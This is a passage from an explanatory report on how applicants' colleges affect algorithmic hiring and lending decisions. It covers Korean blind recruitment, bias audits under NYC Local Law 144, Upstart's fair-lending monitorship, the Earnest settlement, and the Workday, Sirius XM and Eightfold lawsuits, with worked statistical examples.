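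Critics say that blind recruitment made hiring worse. In 2022, President Yoon Suk Yeol's government decided to end it at public research institutes. Selectors there had to judge publications with the school and the corresponding author's name deleted, and they couldn't see recommendation letters, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Yoon "Abolish Blind Recruitment in Public Research Institutions"*. These are serious losses in research hiring, but most of them came from hiding information other than the university. The column replies that the institutes could still assess papers and patents, and an institute could allow letters and authors' names and still hide where applicants had studied.

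The Korea International Trade Association also gave up blind hiring, starting with its 2024 recruits. It had struggled to identify suitable people from a written test and interviews, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Preventing Blind Hiring... KITA to Abolish Blind Recruitment Starting Next Year*. The association now allows applicants to give their major, courses and grades. An employer could allow this and still keep the university's name hidden.

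The evidence that blind hiring led to bad matches is weaker. *Turns out knowing little about a job applicant is less than ideal* cites a 2020 Korea Institute of Public Finance study showing that more people left some state-owned companies in 2017 than in 2013. But the policy began partway through 2017, so many of those who left that year must have joined under the old rules.

The policy still covers mainly the public sector. Korean law forbids private employers to discriminate by educational background "without reasonable grounds", but they can ask where an applicant studied. A bill to ban that question was still before parliament in February 2026. By then, 46 of the 160 largest business groups had adopted blind hiring or formally banned discrimination by academic background, according to Cho.

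Firms can favour particular universities without using software. In September 2026, the defence company Hanwha Aerospace apologised for internal guidelines that targeted applicants of certain ages from specific universities. Lee (2026) reports in *Hanwha Aerospace apologizes over controversial hiring guidelines* that the labour ministry had already opened an inspection.

Park Nam-gi, a professor emeritus of education who opposes the bill, told Cho that Korean universities select strictly on ability and that elite graduates will dominate any selection based on merit. Park would rather limit any one university to, say, 5% of those hired. Such a cap could force an employer to reject a strong applicant because it had already hired the maximum from that applicant's university. The cap might also change little. At 5% each, the three SKY universities could take 15% of the places, nearly twice their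 combined share at public institutions before blind hiring began.

### Applicants who lose when the college disappears

Redacting college names does the most harm to applicants whose college is the strongest part of their résumé. A student from a poor family may have won a place at a top university but spent summers working in a shop instead of doing unpaid internships. Without the college's name, that student's résumé may look worse than a richer classmate's.

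The statistical model from the discussion of the employer's case for prestige shows the size of the trade-off. Graduates of two colleges average 70 and 60 in ability, with a standard deviation of 10 within each college, and one applicant from each scores 70 on a test with a standard error of 10. An employer who sees the colleges estimates the applicants' ability at 70 and 65. If equal numbers apply from each college and the employer can't see the colleges, the estimate for both applicants is about 67.8, which is 2.2 points lower for the applicant from the stronger college and 2.8 points higher for the other.

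With a better test, one with a standard error of 5, the first applicant loses only 0.8 points when the college is hidden. So an employer that removes college names should also add a work sample or a skills test. Otherwise the screener will rely more on the remaining information, which may include internships, hobbies and other things that money can buy.

Redacting the college but not the name could also hurt Black graduates of elite universities. In Gaddis's experiment, an elite degree raised the response rate for Black applicants from 7% to 13%. If employers couldn't see the university and responded to all Black applicants at the average of those two rates, the rate for elite graduates would fall to 10%. White applicants would average about 14.5%, so the racial gap would remain. Real employers might not respond this way, but the example is a good reason to redact names and colleges together.

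Removing the college name from résumés could help or hurt HBCU graduates. A screener that marks them down would have less basis for doing so, but models like those in Karvonen and Marks's experiment would no longer favour them. An employer can find out by scoring a sample of résumés with and without the college name and checking whose scores change. If the scores also predict job performance less well without the name, that is evidence that it was adding useful information.

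### What bias audits miss

Few employers have to run a check like that. New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires an annual independent bias audit of automated hiring tools and a published summary. The auditor compares selection rates or scores by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but not by college.

Comparing pass rates by sex and race is a poor way to detect bias against a college. Suppose a screener rejects every HBCU graduate and passes half of all other applicants. If one Black applicant in eleven attended an HBCU, as in national enrolment, about 45% of Black applicants pass. That is 0.91 times the rate for everyone else, which is above the four-fifths threshold. If a screener instead rejected every graduate of a women's college, women would still pass at more than 0.99 times the men's rate, so either screener could pass an audit based on these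 comparisons.

Pooling makes audits even less sensitive because it can hide adverse impact in individual positions. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's guidance appears to let a vendor merge data from different jobs and even different employers. In their study of 4 million real applications, the vendor pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants overall, a ratio of 0.90. But 10.6% of the positions with enough data had adverse impact against Black applicants, even after a correction for testing so many positions.

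Those positions received 25.9% of the applications from Black candidates, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one. (Stanford HAI's summary of the study gives 26% as a share of applicants, but the paper reports it as a share of applications.) If the tool had recommended Black candidates for those jobs at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward.

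These results come from online games, not résumés. Applicants played 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed, and the models compared their play with that of at least 50 current employees in the role. The models didn't use college names, so the finding applies to résumé screeners only as a warning about averages. The true number of affected positions could be higher or lower than the estimate because about 60% of applicants didn't report their race.

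Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring adverse impact separately for each position. That is right for race, but it would rarely work for colleges, because too few applicants to each position would come from the relevant colleges. The average position in their data drew 2,404 applications. If those applicants had attended colleges in proportion to national enrolment, about 37 would have come from HBCUs and 8 from women's colleges. The researchers analysed a position only if it had at least 30 applicants from a group, and almost no position would have that many from women's colleges.

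An auditor can run a counterfactual résumé test even if no Smith graduate has ever applied, by putting "Howard", "Smith" and a comparable control college on a thousand résumés for the same job and measuring the differences directly. Local Law 144 doesn't require such a test. It also doesn't cover every employer that might need one, because employers have some discretion in deciding whether their tools fall within its scope. Research that Bommasani and colleagues cite suggests that this discretion has made the law much less effective.

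## Loan pricing by college at Upstart and Earnest

Outside scrutiny of how companies use college data has gone further in lending than in hiring. A consumer group tested the online lending platform Upstart by changing only the borrower's college, and an independent monitor then spent about three years examining Upstart's model. Separately, the student lender Earnest agreed to a settlement that bars it from using two measures of an applicant's college. Both companies had assessed individual graduates using facts about their college's students as a group.

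### The same borrower with three colleges

Upstart's machine-learning model decides whether applicants get a loan from one of its partner banks or investors, and at what price. The model uses more than 1,500 variables, including education and employment, which Upstart says help it assess people with short credit histories.

The Student Borrower Protection Center (2020), an advocacy group, describes its test in *Educational Redlining*. It used Upstart's public rate-quote tool to ask for $30,000 to refinance student loans. The invented borrower was a 24-year-old analyst in New York City with a computer science degree, a $50,000 salary and $5,000 in savings. These are the quotes for a five-year loan:

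| | New York University | New Mexico State | Howard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual percentage rate (interest and fee) | 16.34% | 19.23% | 21.29% |
| Origination fee | $1,231 | $1,862 | $1,960 |
| Total repaid | $42,288 | $44,011 | $45,785 |

The Center gives the difference between Howard and New York University (NYU) as $3,499, although its printed totals differ by $3,497, probably because of rounding. The real difference was larger, because the fee is deducted from the $30,000 loan. To pay off as much old debt as the NYU graduate, the Howard graduate would have needed to borrow about $780 more. At the same rate, that raises the difference to nearly $4,700.

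On a three-year loan, however, the Howard graduate would have repaid only $583 more. The totals and fees imply that the rates differed by about two percentage points, compared with five on the longer loan, so the test doesn't give a single figure for how much more a Howard graduate would pay.

Howard and NYU differ in selectivity as well as racial makeup, so the quotes can't show that the model treated Howard as a sign of race. In *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model*, Relman Colfax (2021), the civil rights law firm that became the monitor, recounts how Upstart later explained its use of colleges to a group of senators. Upstart sorted about 2,700 colleges into eight groups, mainly by their students' average admissions test scores. More than 95% of HBCUs fell in the bottom half. Such a ranking can raise prices for HBCU graduates without using any information about race.

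### Upstart's reply and the agreement

Upstart disputed the test, in which the Center had requested 26 quotes over two and a half months, all using one person's credit report. Upstart said that both the report and its model changed during that time, and that these changes explained about half of the price differences. The Center replied that no relevant change in credit score occurred in the period its findings covered. Relman Colfax did not take a side. Even if Upstart was right, about half of the price difference between Howard and NYU would remain, roughly $1,750.

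Upstart also pointed out that the Howard applicant got a better rate than about half of the 26. That is evidence against a uniform penalty for HBCUs, but a Howard graduate could get a better rate than half the list and still pay more than an otherwise identical NYU graduate. Upstart's last objection was that no two real applicants would match on 1,500 variables. That is true, but the same objection would rule out every counterfactual test.

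Upstart's best defence was the comparison with traditional lending. It had reported to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, that its model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional credit model would, at interest rates 16% lower on average. Approvals rose by between 23% and 29% for every racial, ethnic and sex group tested. The Bureau did not replicate the analysis. If the figures are right, a Howard graduate might have been better off with Upstart than with a conventional lender, yet still worse off than an otherwise identical NYU graduate. Likewise, a hiring screener can be fairer than the recruiter it replaces and still mark down applicants from a college for no good reason.

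In December 2020, Upstart, the Center and the civil rights organisation NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020) agreed to appoint Relman Colfax as monitor. The monitor was to determine whether Upstart's model had an adverse impact on any protected group and, if so, whether a less discriminatory model could predict equally well.

Before the testing began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by test scores to grouping them by their graduates' average income. It also adjusted the incomes for "minority-serving institutions," which it defined as colleges where at least 80% of students belong to the same racial group. Suppose graduates of these colleges earn $40,000 on average and graduates of other colleges earn $50,000 (invented figures). A minority-serving college whose graduates earn $44,000 is 10% above its group's average, so the model treats it like a college outside the group whose graduates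 earn $55,000.

This adjustment removes the average difference between the two sets of colleges. But Black students make up less than 80% of HBCU enrolment nationally, so some HBCUs probably fall below the threshold and get no adjustment. An employer that copied the method would also have to consider whether employment law allows it to adjust colleges by their students' race.

Upstart made these changes before the monitor's tests, so the monitor never tested the model that produced the Howard quote. Its findings therefore can't settle the argument about the 2020 test.

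### What the monitor found

The monitor looked for close proxies, meaning variables that predict repayment solely or largely because they correlate with a protected trait. It found no quantitative evidence that any single variable was a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age. A college group can correlate with race and still pass this test if it predicts repayment for other reasons. The method could not detect proxies that the model created by combining several variables.

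The monitor did find that Black applicants were approved less often than white applicants. It divided the approval rate for Black applicants by the rate for white applicants and treated a ratio below 0.90 as a meaningful difference, a stricter standard than the four-fifths rule. The ratio was below 0.90 in each of the three quarters examined in 2021 and 2022. Differences in interest rates were too small to meet the monitor's threshold.

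These comparisons were deliberately not adjusted for income or credit history, so they don't show that Upstart treated equally creditworthy applicants differently. They also reflect the whole model and don't isolate the effect of the college. The monitor considered the approval gap a reason to look for a better model, not a violation in itself.

In the third report in the series, Relman Colfax (2022) describes how the monitor searched for one by removing different combinations of variables and changing the model's training settings. It focused on two of the results:

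| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Loans accepted by applicants | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Investors' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Both models raised the approval ratio for Black applicants, and Model 4 brought every group to at least 0.90. The error scale is confidential, so outsiders can't tell how large 4.8 points is relative to the total. The monitor, whose limit was 10 points, said it would probably have recommended Model 2. But Upstart replaced its model before the analysis was finished, so the monitor recommended that Upstart apply the same method to future versions.

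### The dispute over accuracy

Upstart adopted most of the monitor's recommendations but rejected its test of whether a fairer model is accurate enough. An invented example shows how the two sides could reach opposite conclusions from the same results:

| Prediction error (all numbers invented) | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 480 | 500 | 520 | 500 |
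| Fairer model | 485 | 505 | 525 | 505 |

Upstart compares the models batch by batch and would conclude that the fairer model is less accurate, because it is 5 points worse in every batch. The monitor considers how uncertain the current model's average is. Here the standard error is about 11.5 points, so an average of 505 is well within the range that Upstart already accepts by using the current model.

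Upstart's method is better at detecting a small loss of accuracy, because a difficult batch affects both models and comparing them cancels out that effect. But a detectable loss may be too small to matter to a business. The monitor also warned that lenders would rarely, if ever, adopt a fairer model if it had to match the current model's accuracy exactly, because they have optimised the current model for accuracy.

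The monitor's limit also has a weakness, because it depends on how much testing the lender does rather than how much accuracy the lender needs. With 15 batches instead of five, the limit would have fallen from 10 points to about 5, with no change in Upstart's business. Model 2 would have passed either way, but only narrowly.

The other evidence on Model 2 is mixed. Model 2 identified defaulters as well as Upstart's model did, so its extra error probably came mostly from predicting who would repay early. In a separate experiment, a fairer model that was 8.9 points worse on loans from the training period was only 0.4 points worse on later loans, but the monitor had used some of the later data to choose that model's variables, which may have improved the later result. The 3.6% fall in expected profit measures the cost to investors more directly, but the calculation assumes that the current model's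 predictions are correct.

Upstart and the monitor never agreed. In the final report, Relman Colfax (2024) acknowledges that a court could accept Upstart's position. Upstart proposed its own method for finding fairer models and said it could substantially reduce the approval gap, but the monitor did not validate this.

### Earnest and the cohort default rate

The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2025) announced its settlement with Earnest on July 10, 2025, in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*. One allegation concerned the cohort default rate, a federal figure for the average rate at which a college's students default on their loans.

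According to the settlement, the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, Earnest used this rate to score applicants for student loan refinancing until September 13, 2017. A higher total score led to better loan terms. The office alleged that the default rate affected both approvals and terms, and that it was more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than white applicants. The office did not quantify the effect. Earnest denied the allegations and admitted no violation.

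Pricing loans by college was already controversial when Earnest launched its refinancing product in 2015. In 2007, Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, compared it to redlining, with the college in place of the neighbourhood. In 2014, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a bank regulator, prohibited the student lender Sallie Mae from using cohort default rates.

People chose the variables and weights in Earnest's refinancing model based on what they thought would predict default, although the office presented the case as one about AI. The office also alleged that Earnest designed a later model, for new student loans, partly to reproduce the earlier lending decisions. Amazon's résumé scorer reproduced past decisions in much the same way.

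Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million, but that sum also covers allegations unrelated to colleges, including that it automatically rejected applicants without at least a green card. Earnest must not use the cohort default rate or "school rank" in its models. It must also test the models for discrimination every year, keep records of its decisions for four years and report to the attorney general. Earnest is not explicitly barred from using other facts about colleges, such as the graduate incomes that Upstart uses, but it would have to include any model that used them in the annual tests.

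### Charging each graduate for the average

A simple calculation shows how a college average becomes an individual's price. Suppose that a lender makes one-year loans, loses the whole amount when a borrower defaults, and needs a 4% return overall. If a share *p* of borrowers default, the lender must charge an interest rate *r* such that

$$(1+r)(1-p) = 1.04, \qquad r = \frac{0.04+p}{1-p}$$

If 5% of one college's graduates default and 10% of another's do, their interest rates are 9.5% and 15.6%. On a $10,000 loan, a graduate of the second college pays about $608 more. Every graduate of that college is charged the higher rate because five more in every hundred default, and the 90 who repay bear the cost.

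The lender can reasonably answer that it doesn't know in advance which ten will default. That is a good argument if the lender knows only the college, but lenders also see income, savings and credit history. Suppose the second college has more defaults only because its graduates earn less. Two applicants, one from each college, who both earn $50,000 are then equally risky, and the college adds no information. A model fitted to enough repayment records would give the college almost no weight once it included income. A scorecard with weights chosen by hand, like Earnest's, could still charge the applicant from the second college more because other graduates of that college earn less.

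Grouping colleges makes the average cruder. Upstart's eight groups contained an average of about 340 colleges each, so the model did not distinguish a Howard graduate from graduates of many other colleges with similar test scores. A borrower can improve a credit record by paying bills on time but cannot change the test scores of students at other colleges in the group.

### From loans to jobs

A hiring model that sorts colleges into tiers has the same problem. If it uses admissions scores, most HBCUs will probably rank low regardless of how well they teach. Using graduate income is not obviously better. If earlier employers underpaid Black graduates, an HBCU will rank lower because of its graduates' average income, and the model will repeat that discrimination.

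Lenders and employers also lack data on how the people they turned down would have performed. Upstart's training data included only loans that it had approved and applicants had accepted, so the data could not show how many rejected applicants would have repaid. Similarly, a firm that hires only from a short list of colleges has no data on how anyone else would have done in the job.

Although attending Howard raised the price of an Upstart loan, naming Howard or Morehouse raised a candidate's chance of an interview in Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiment. Upstart's model used a ranking of colleges by test scores, while theirs responded to the college's name.

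The outcome is also easier to measure in lending. A missed payment has a date and an amount, while measures of job performance often depend on a manager's opinion. Default is still an imperfect measure, because a higher price can itself make default more likely. The Howard borrower, for example, would have owed about $763 a month, compared with $705 for the NYU borrower. But a lender can check whether the college predicts repayment after accounting for income and credit history. An employer can run a similar check on job performance, but the result depends on how accurate its performance reviews are.

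A lender can approve two applicants and charge one of them more, but an employer with a single vacancy has to reject one. A small difference in score can therefore keep an applicant from getting the job.

Lending and hiring also fall under different laws. The monitor applied the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act, and Massachusetts relied on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its own consumer protection law. Hiring falls mainly under Title VII. Neither lending case led to a court ruling, so neither is a binding precedent, even for lenders.

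The credit act also requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons, which Title VII does not require of employers. Massachusetts alleged that Earnest's staff chose these reasons from a menu that sometimes left out some education variables, so some applicants received inaccurate explanations.

Testing is also harder in hiring. The Center could get 26 prices from a public website, but job applicants rarely see their scores. Someone who sent an employer 26 versions of a résumé would learn at most which ones led to an interview. Outsiders usually need the employer's or vendor's cooperation, or a court order, to find out how a private screener scores colleges.

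## The lawsuits against Workday, Sirius XM and Eightfold

Three lawsuits in American courts could force companies to show how their hiring software treats an applicant's college. As of early December 2026, none of the courts had decided whether a college lowered anyone's score. In the Workday case, the plaintiff, a Morehouse graduate, claims that the software company's tools disproportionately reject Black applicants, and that claim is still pending. A claim against the broadcaster Sirius XM directly alleges that software used colleges as a proxy for race, but that case is at an early stage. The case against Eightfold might reveal a college rating more directly than the other two, although it does not allege discrimination.

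### A Morehouse degree in the Workday case

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty, sued the company in 2023. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes his allegations. Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs from 2017 onwards at companies that used Workday's platform, and got none. He has a finance degree from Morehouse, the HBCU for men, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. The requirements for one job, at Hewlett Packard, allegedly matched the contract work he was already doing there. He applied for another job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m.

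The complaint alleges that hiring software can infer race from facts such as "zip code, college attended, and membership in certain groups". Mobley's résumé gave his college and his graduation year, 1995, which together suggested that he was Black, male and over forty. Judge Rita Lin agreed that Workday's tools could plausibly have inferred his race and age. But a judge must accept a complaint's factual allegations as true at that stage, so she made no finding about what the software did.

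The degree also mattered little to the claim that survived. Lin discussed it under the intentional discrimination claim, which she dismissed because Mobley had alleged no facts showing that Workday meant to discriminate. She let the disparate impact claim continue for other reasons, including the number and timing of the rejections, the alleged bias in Workday's training data, and the personality tests and pymetrics games that Workday's tools allegedly drew on. The pymetrics models that Bommasani and colleagues studied did not use college names.

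A hundred rejections in a row may be weaker evidence than they seem. If each application had a 7% chance of a response, the rate Gaddis found for Black applicants from less selective universities, a hundred applications would all fail less than once in a thousand times. If the chance was only 1%, they would all fail 37% of the time. The calculation assumes that the outcomes were independent, but Mobley presumably sent much the same résumé each time, and a weakness in it could have hurt every application. The rejection at 1:50 a.m. suggests that a machine made the decision, but not that his college affected it. He could also have been rejected automatically for failing a yes-or-no question from the employer. Still, Lin needed only a plausible inference to let the case continue.

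### When a software vendor is liable

Workday argued that discrimination law did not cover it because it was only a vendor. Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024. *California Court Dismisses Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit* (Karasik, Maatman and Schaller, 2024) called that ruling helpful for companies facing such claims. Six months later, Lin let a revised complaint proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. She reasoned that a company becomes an employer's agent under Title VII when the employer delegates a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants. She rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had found the jobs himself.

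At the hearing, Lin asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor whose tool screens out everyone who attended an HBCU. The vendor knows this, but the employers using it do not. The lawyer conceded that such employers could not be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that nobody would be liable unless the law also covered the vendor. Mobley does not allege that Workday sold such a tool, but Lin's example assumes that deliberately excluding HBCU graduates can be intentional race discrimination, even if the software has no field for race.

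Not every vendor is an agent. Lin gave the example of an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort workers by birth date and drop everyone over forty. The spreadsheet company would not be liable, because its product takes no part in deciding whom to hire. By the same reasoning, if a recruiter sets an Ivy-only filter, the employer is probably responsible, not the vendor. If the vendor's own model learned to prefer Ivy League graduates, the vendor could be liable too.

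### Which race claims are still alive

The table lists the main rulings on the claims.

| Date | Lin's decision | Effect on the race claims |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Dismissed the first complaint but let Mobley revise it | Mobley had to plead them again |
| July 2024 | Accepted disparate impact claims against Workday as an agent and dismissed the intentional claims | Disparate impact claim continued |
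| May 2025 | Let other applicants over forty join the age claim | None |
| March 2026 | Held that applicants can bring disparate impact claims under federal age law, but dismissed the California claims with a chance to revise them | California race claim needed more facts |
| June 2026 | Accepted the revised California claims | California race claim continued, but a new claim for Asian Americans failed |
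| July 2026 | Refused Workday an early appeal on the age ruling | None |

The May 2025 ruling attracted the most attention, but it concerned only age. According to Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*, Lin found that the applicants shared one question, whether Workday's recommendation system had a disparate impact on people over forty, and that their claims would "rise and fall together". Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* explains that the decision let Mobley notify similar applicants and invite them to join. The ruling was preliminary, and Workday could challenge it after the two sides exchanged evidence.

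The March 2026 ruling also mainly concerned age. In it, Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact (HR Dive, 2026). Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that she later refused to let the company take that question straight to the appeals court.

Two race claims remain, both concerning Black applicants. One is Mobley's disparate impact claim under Title VII, and the other falls under California's employment discrimination law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Lin allowed the California claims in June 2026 because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Applicants in other states may therefore be able to rely on California law.

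FaithLinh Rowe, another plaintiff, tried to add a disparate impact claim as an Asian American. Lin dismissed it because Rowe had not asked permission to add it, without deciding whether the tools disadvantage Asian applicants. Lin said in 2024 that Mobley could ask to restore the claim of intentional race discrimination if evidence of intent emerged.

The plaintiffs have added claims of sex discrimination as well. A penalty on women's college graduates would belong there, if anyone alleged one.

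### Workday's defence

Lin's next major decision is whether the plaintiffs can sue on behalf of whole groups of applicants. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked her to reject proposed classes for race, sex, age and disability, and to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Lin will hear the arguments on March 9, 2027. The plaintiffs' lawyers could also be a problem, because Lin said in January 2026 that evidence indicated they had been "asleep at the wheel", according to Law360.

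Workday says that each employer makes its own hiring decisions and chooses which features to switch on. The lawsuit challenges three features. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for new openings. Workday says that two companies built these features and trained them on different data. It argues that a court could judge its role only one job at a time.

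That is a serious objection to a claim about colleges, because a model might mark down Morehouse graduates at one employer, favour them at another and not use the college at all at a third. The objection is weaker if the features share a component that treats the college the same way at every employer. Lin found in 2024 that Mobley had plausibly alleged some common component, but Mobley now needs evidence of one.

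Workday also points out that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison would be a good test if it covered all applicants. People who join a lawsuit over rejections will mostly report rejections, whatever software the employer used. A better test would compare interview rates for white applicants (*W*) and Black applicants (*B*) at similar employers with the feature on and off:

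$$\text{effect on the racial gap} = (W_{\text{on}} - B_{\text{on}}) - (W_{\text{off}} - B_{\text{off}})$$

In an invented example, employers with the feature on interview 20% of white applicants and 14% of Black applicants, while employers with it off interview 20% and 17%. The feature would then appear to have widened the gap from 3 to 6 percentage points. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation. If that is accurate, it is a significant weakness in the plaintiffs' case.

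Workday told HR Dive that its AI recruiting tools "are not trained to use — or even identify — protected characteristics" such as race. This doesn't answer the allegation about proxies, because a model can penalise an HBCU without any input for race. But no public evidence shows that Workday's tools react to Morehouse, let alone penalise it. The models that Karvonen and Marks tested favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse.

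### Harper's claim against Sirius XM

Arshon Harper sued Sirius XM in federal court in Michigan on August 4, 2025, without a lawyer. Harper, a Black man from Detroit with about ten years of IT experience, had applied for roughly 150 jobs at the company. According to FairNow's *SiriusXM Sued for Alleged AI Hiring Bias*, only one application led to an interview, and Sirius XM rejected him afterwards.

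Sirius XM allegedly used the iCIMS Applicant Tracking System to manage and screen applications. Fisher Phillips' *Another Employer Faces AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* describes Harper's claim that the system scored applicants on their educational institutions, home zip codes and employment history, which stood in for race. He also alleges that the scoring repeated past bias because it relied on historical hiring data. His complaint claims both disparate impact and intentional discrimination. He wants to represent other Black applicants and is asking the court to order Sirius XM to stop using the system or change it substantially.

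Suing the employer avoids the dispute over whether a vendor is the employer's agent. It also avoids part of Workday's objection, because one company presumably used the system fairly consistently. But accounts of the case by Fisher Phillips and the National Law Review don't name Harper's college. If he attended a predominantly white institution, its name would reveal little about his race, and his zip code or work history would be more plausible proxies. The 150 rejections are also ambiguous, because a company that receives so many applications from one person may start to ignore them, whatever that person's race.

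Harper has no lawyer, which will make it harder to represent other applicants, since federal courts generally don't let people without one represent a class. Harper's claim of intentional discrimination faces the same problem that defeated Mobley's, although the California ruling does not bind a court in Michigan.

*The Monday Coffee Brief* (August 17, 2026), a review of the case by the law firm Metz Lewis, describes no defence by Sirius XM. It says the case was still in its early stages and the court had made no factual findings. Sirius XM could argue, as Workday does, that recruiters made the decisions. It could also deny that the system scored Harper or used his college.

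An audit table from iCIMS gives favourable rates of 65.9% for white women, 64.4% for Black women and 61.8% for Black men. The lowest of these is 0.94 times the highest, which is within the four-fifths rule. But the table does not separate applicants by college, so it does not show whether HBCU graduates had a lower rate. The combined rate for Black men and women is 63.1%. If one in eleven of them had attended an HBCU, that figure could come from a rate of 33% for HBCU graduates and 66% for the others. Nothing suggests that the software did this, and the table may cover a different tool from the one Harper describes.

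### Eightfold and the right to see a report

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold in January 2026. In their complaint, Outten & Golden and Towards Justice's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, they allege that the company scores applicants from 0 to 5 in half-point steps and that employers typically review only the highly ranked ones. They argue that these scores are consumer reports, which would put them under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the 1970 law that governs credit reports and background checks.

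The complaint alleges that Eightfold gathered information about both plaintiffs' education and used it, along with other data, to judge their suitability. The plaintiffs allege this "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something they believe but can't yet prove. They do not allege that Eightfold rates colleges by quality. The factors they list for its "Match Score" include overlapping skills, seniority, similarity between past employers and the hiring company, and resemblance to successful employees and the hiring manager.

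A college could affect the last of these if the comparison includes education. It could also affect the score through training because, according to the complaint, Eightfold's model learned from tens of millions of past candidate-job pairings with known outcomes. Amazon's scorer seems to have acquired its penalties similarly, from past hiring. Bhaumik's degree is from Bryn Mawr, one of the women's colleges in the test by Iso and colleagues, but she does not claim in the complaint that it counted against her.

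A consumer-reporting claim does not require proof of discrimination because the duties depend on what a company collects and sells. If the law applies, an employer must tell applicants about the report and get their permission before obtaining it. Before rejecting someone because of the report, the employer must provide a copy and a chance to dispute it. The company that produced the report must show applicants the information in their files and its sources on request, and must investigate errors they allege. An applicant whose report rated her college, Bryn Mawr, could see the rating without comparing her treatment with anyone else's.

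This route has limits. The law exempts risk scores and predictors from what a reporting company must disclose on request, so Eightfold could try to withhold a college rating. The copy from the employer might be more useful, but it could show only the final score. The right to dispute a report covers errors, not unfair judgements. A University of Pennsylvania graduate could demand a correction if the software had recorded Penn State instead, but it is much less clear that the graduate could challenge a low rating of the right college as inaccurate.

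Eightfold denies that the law applies. It moved to dismiss the case in April 2026, arguing that it makes software for employers' internal use and isn't a consumer reporting agency, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). The outcome may depend largely on where Eightfold gets its data. The plaintiffs allege that it combines applications with information from sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub, which would make it look more like a company that compiles background reports. Eightfold says that it does "not scrape social media and the like", according to Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*.

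The case has moved from a California state court to federal court (Akin, *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use*, 2026). On October 1, 2026, Mills still described it as an open question whether such scores fall under the law (*AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, 2026).

### Proving that a college affected the outcome

A disparate impact claim must challenge a specific practice, and in 2024 Lin accepted the use of algorithmic screening tools as one. Mobley could therefore win by showing that a tool disproportionately rejected Black applicants, without showing that it considered his attendance at Morehouse, so the case might not establish anything about how the tool treats colleges.

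A narrower claim, that a tool penalises HBCU graduates, needs proof that the software read the college, that the college lowered the score, and that people lost interviews because of the lower score. The software may not have read the college at all, since a feature that compares an applicant's skills with a job posting might not use the education section.

The plaintiff would also have to identify the feature responsible for the rejections. Workday began offering Spotlight and Fetch after buying HiredScore in 2024, according to Maatman and colleagues. Many of the rejections in Mobley's complaint came before then, so those features probably didn't affect them.

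Suppose that a tool puts 40% of applicants in its top band, but only 30% of equally qualified HBCU graduates. Recruiters interview 30% of the people in the top band and 5% of the rest. In this invented example, the interview rates are:

$$\text{other applicants: } 0.40 \times 0.30 + 0.60 \times 0.05 = 15\%$$

$$\text{HBCU graduates: } 0.30 \times 0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.05 = 12.5\%$$

HBCU graduates get one-sixth fewer interviews. But if one Black applicant in eleven attended an HBCU, the average interview rate for all Black applicants falls by 0.23 percentage points, to about 14.8%. A plaintiff would need roughly 190,000 Black applicants and as many other applicants to show that a gap of that size is statistically significant. Even then, the employer could argue that the disparity was too small to matter.

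Comparing HBCU graduates with other Black applicants requires far fewer applicants. About 850 HBCU graduates and 8,500 other Black applicants would be enough to detect the 2.5-point gap. The comparison also holds race constant, although the two groups could still differ in experience or in the jobs they applied for. It would be good evidence that the college affected the outcome, but it wouldn't by itself show the racial disparity that the law requires, so a plaintiff would need both comparisons.

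The argument over Workday's proposed classes is especially important for a claim about HBCUs because few employers have enough applicants to detect a penalty this small. Pooling applicants from many employers could provide a large enough sample, but then Workday can object that the employers used different features and settings.

### Who holds the evidence

Applicants know what they submitted and whether they got an interview. Almost everything else is in the hands of the vendor or the employer:

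| Question | Evidence | Who is likely to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the software read the college? | Model inputs and settings | Vendor and employer |
| Did the college change the score? | The software itself, or earlier tests of it | Vendor |
| Did the score affect the decision? | Scores, cut-offs and recruiters' actions | Employer, often on the vendor's system |
| Did Black applicants do worse? | Applicants' race, college and results | Employer |
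| Do graduates of the favoured colleges perform better? | Performance records | Employer |

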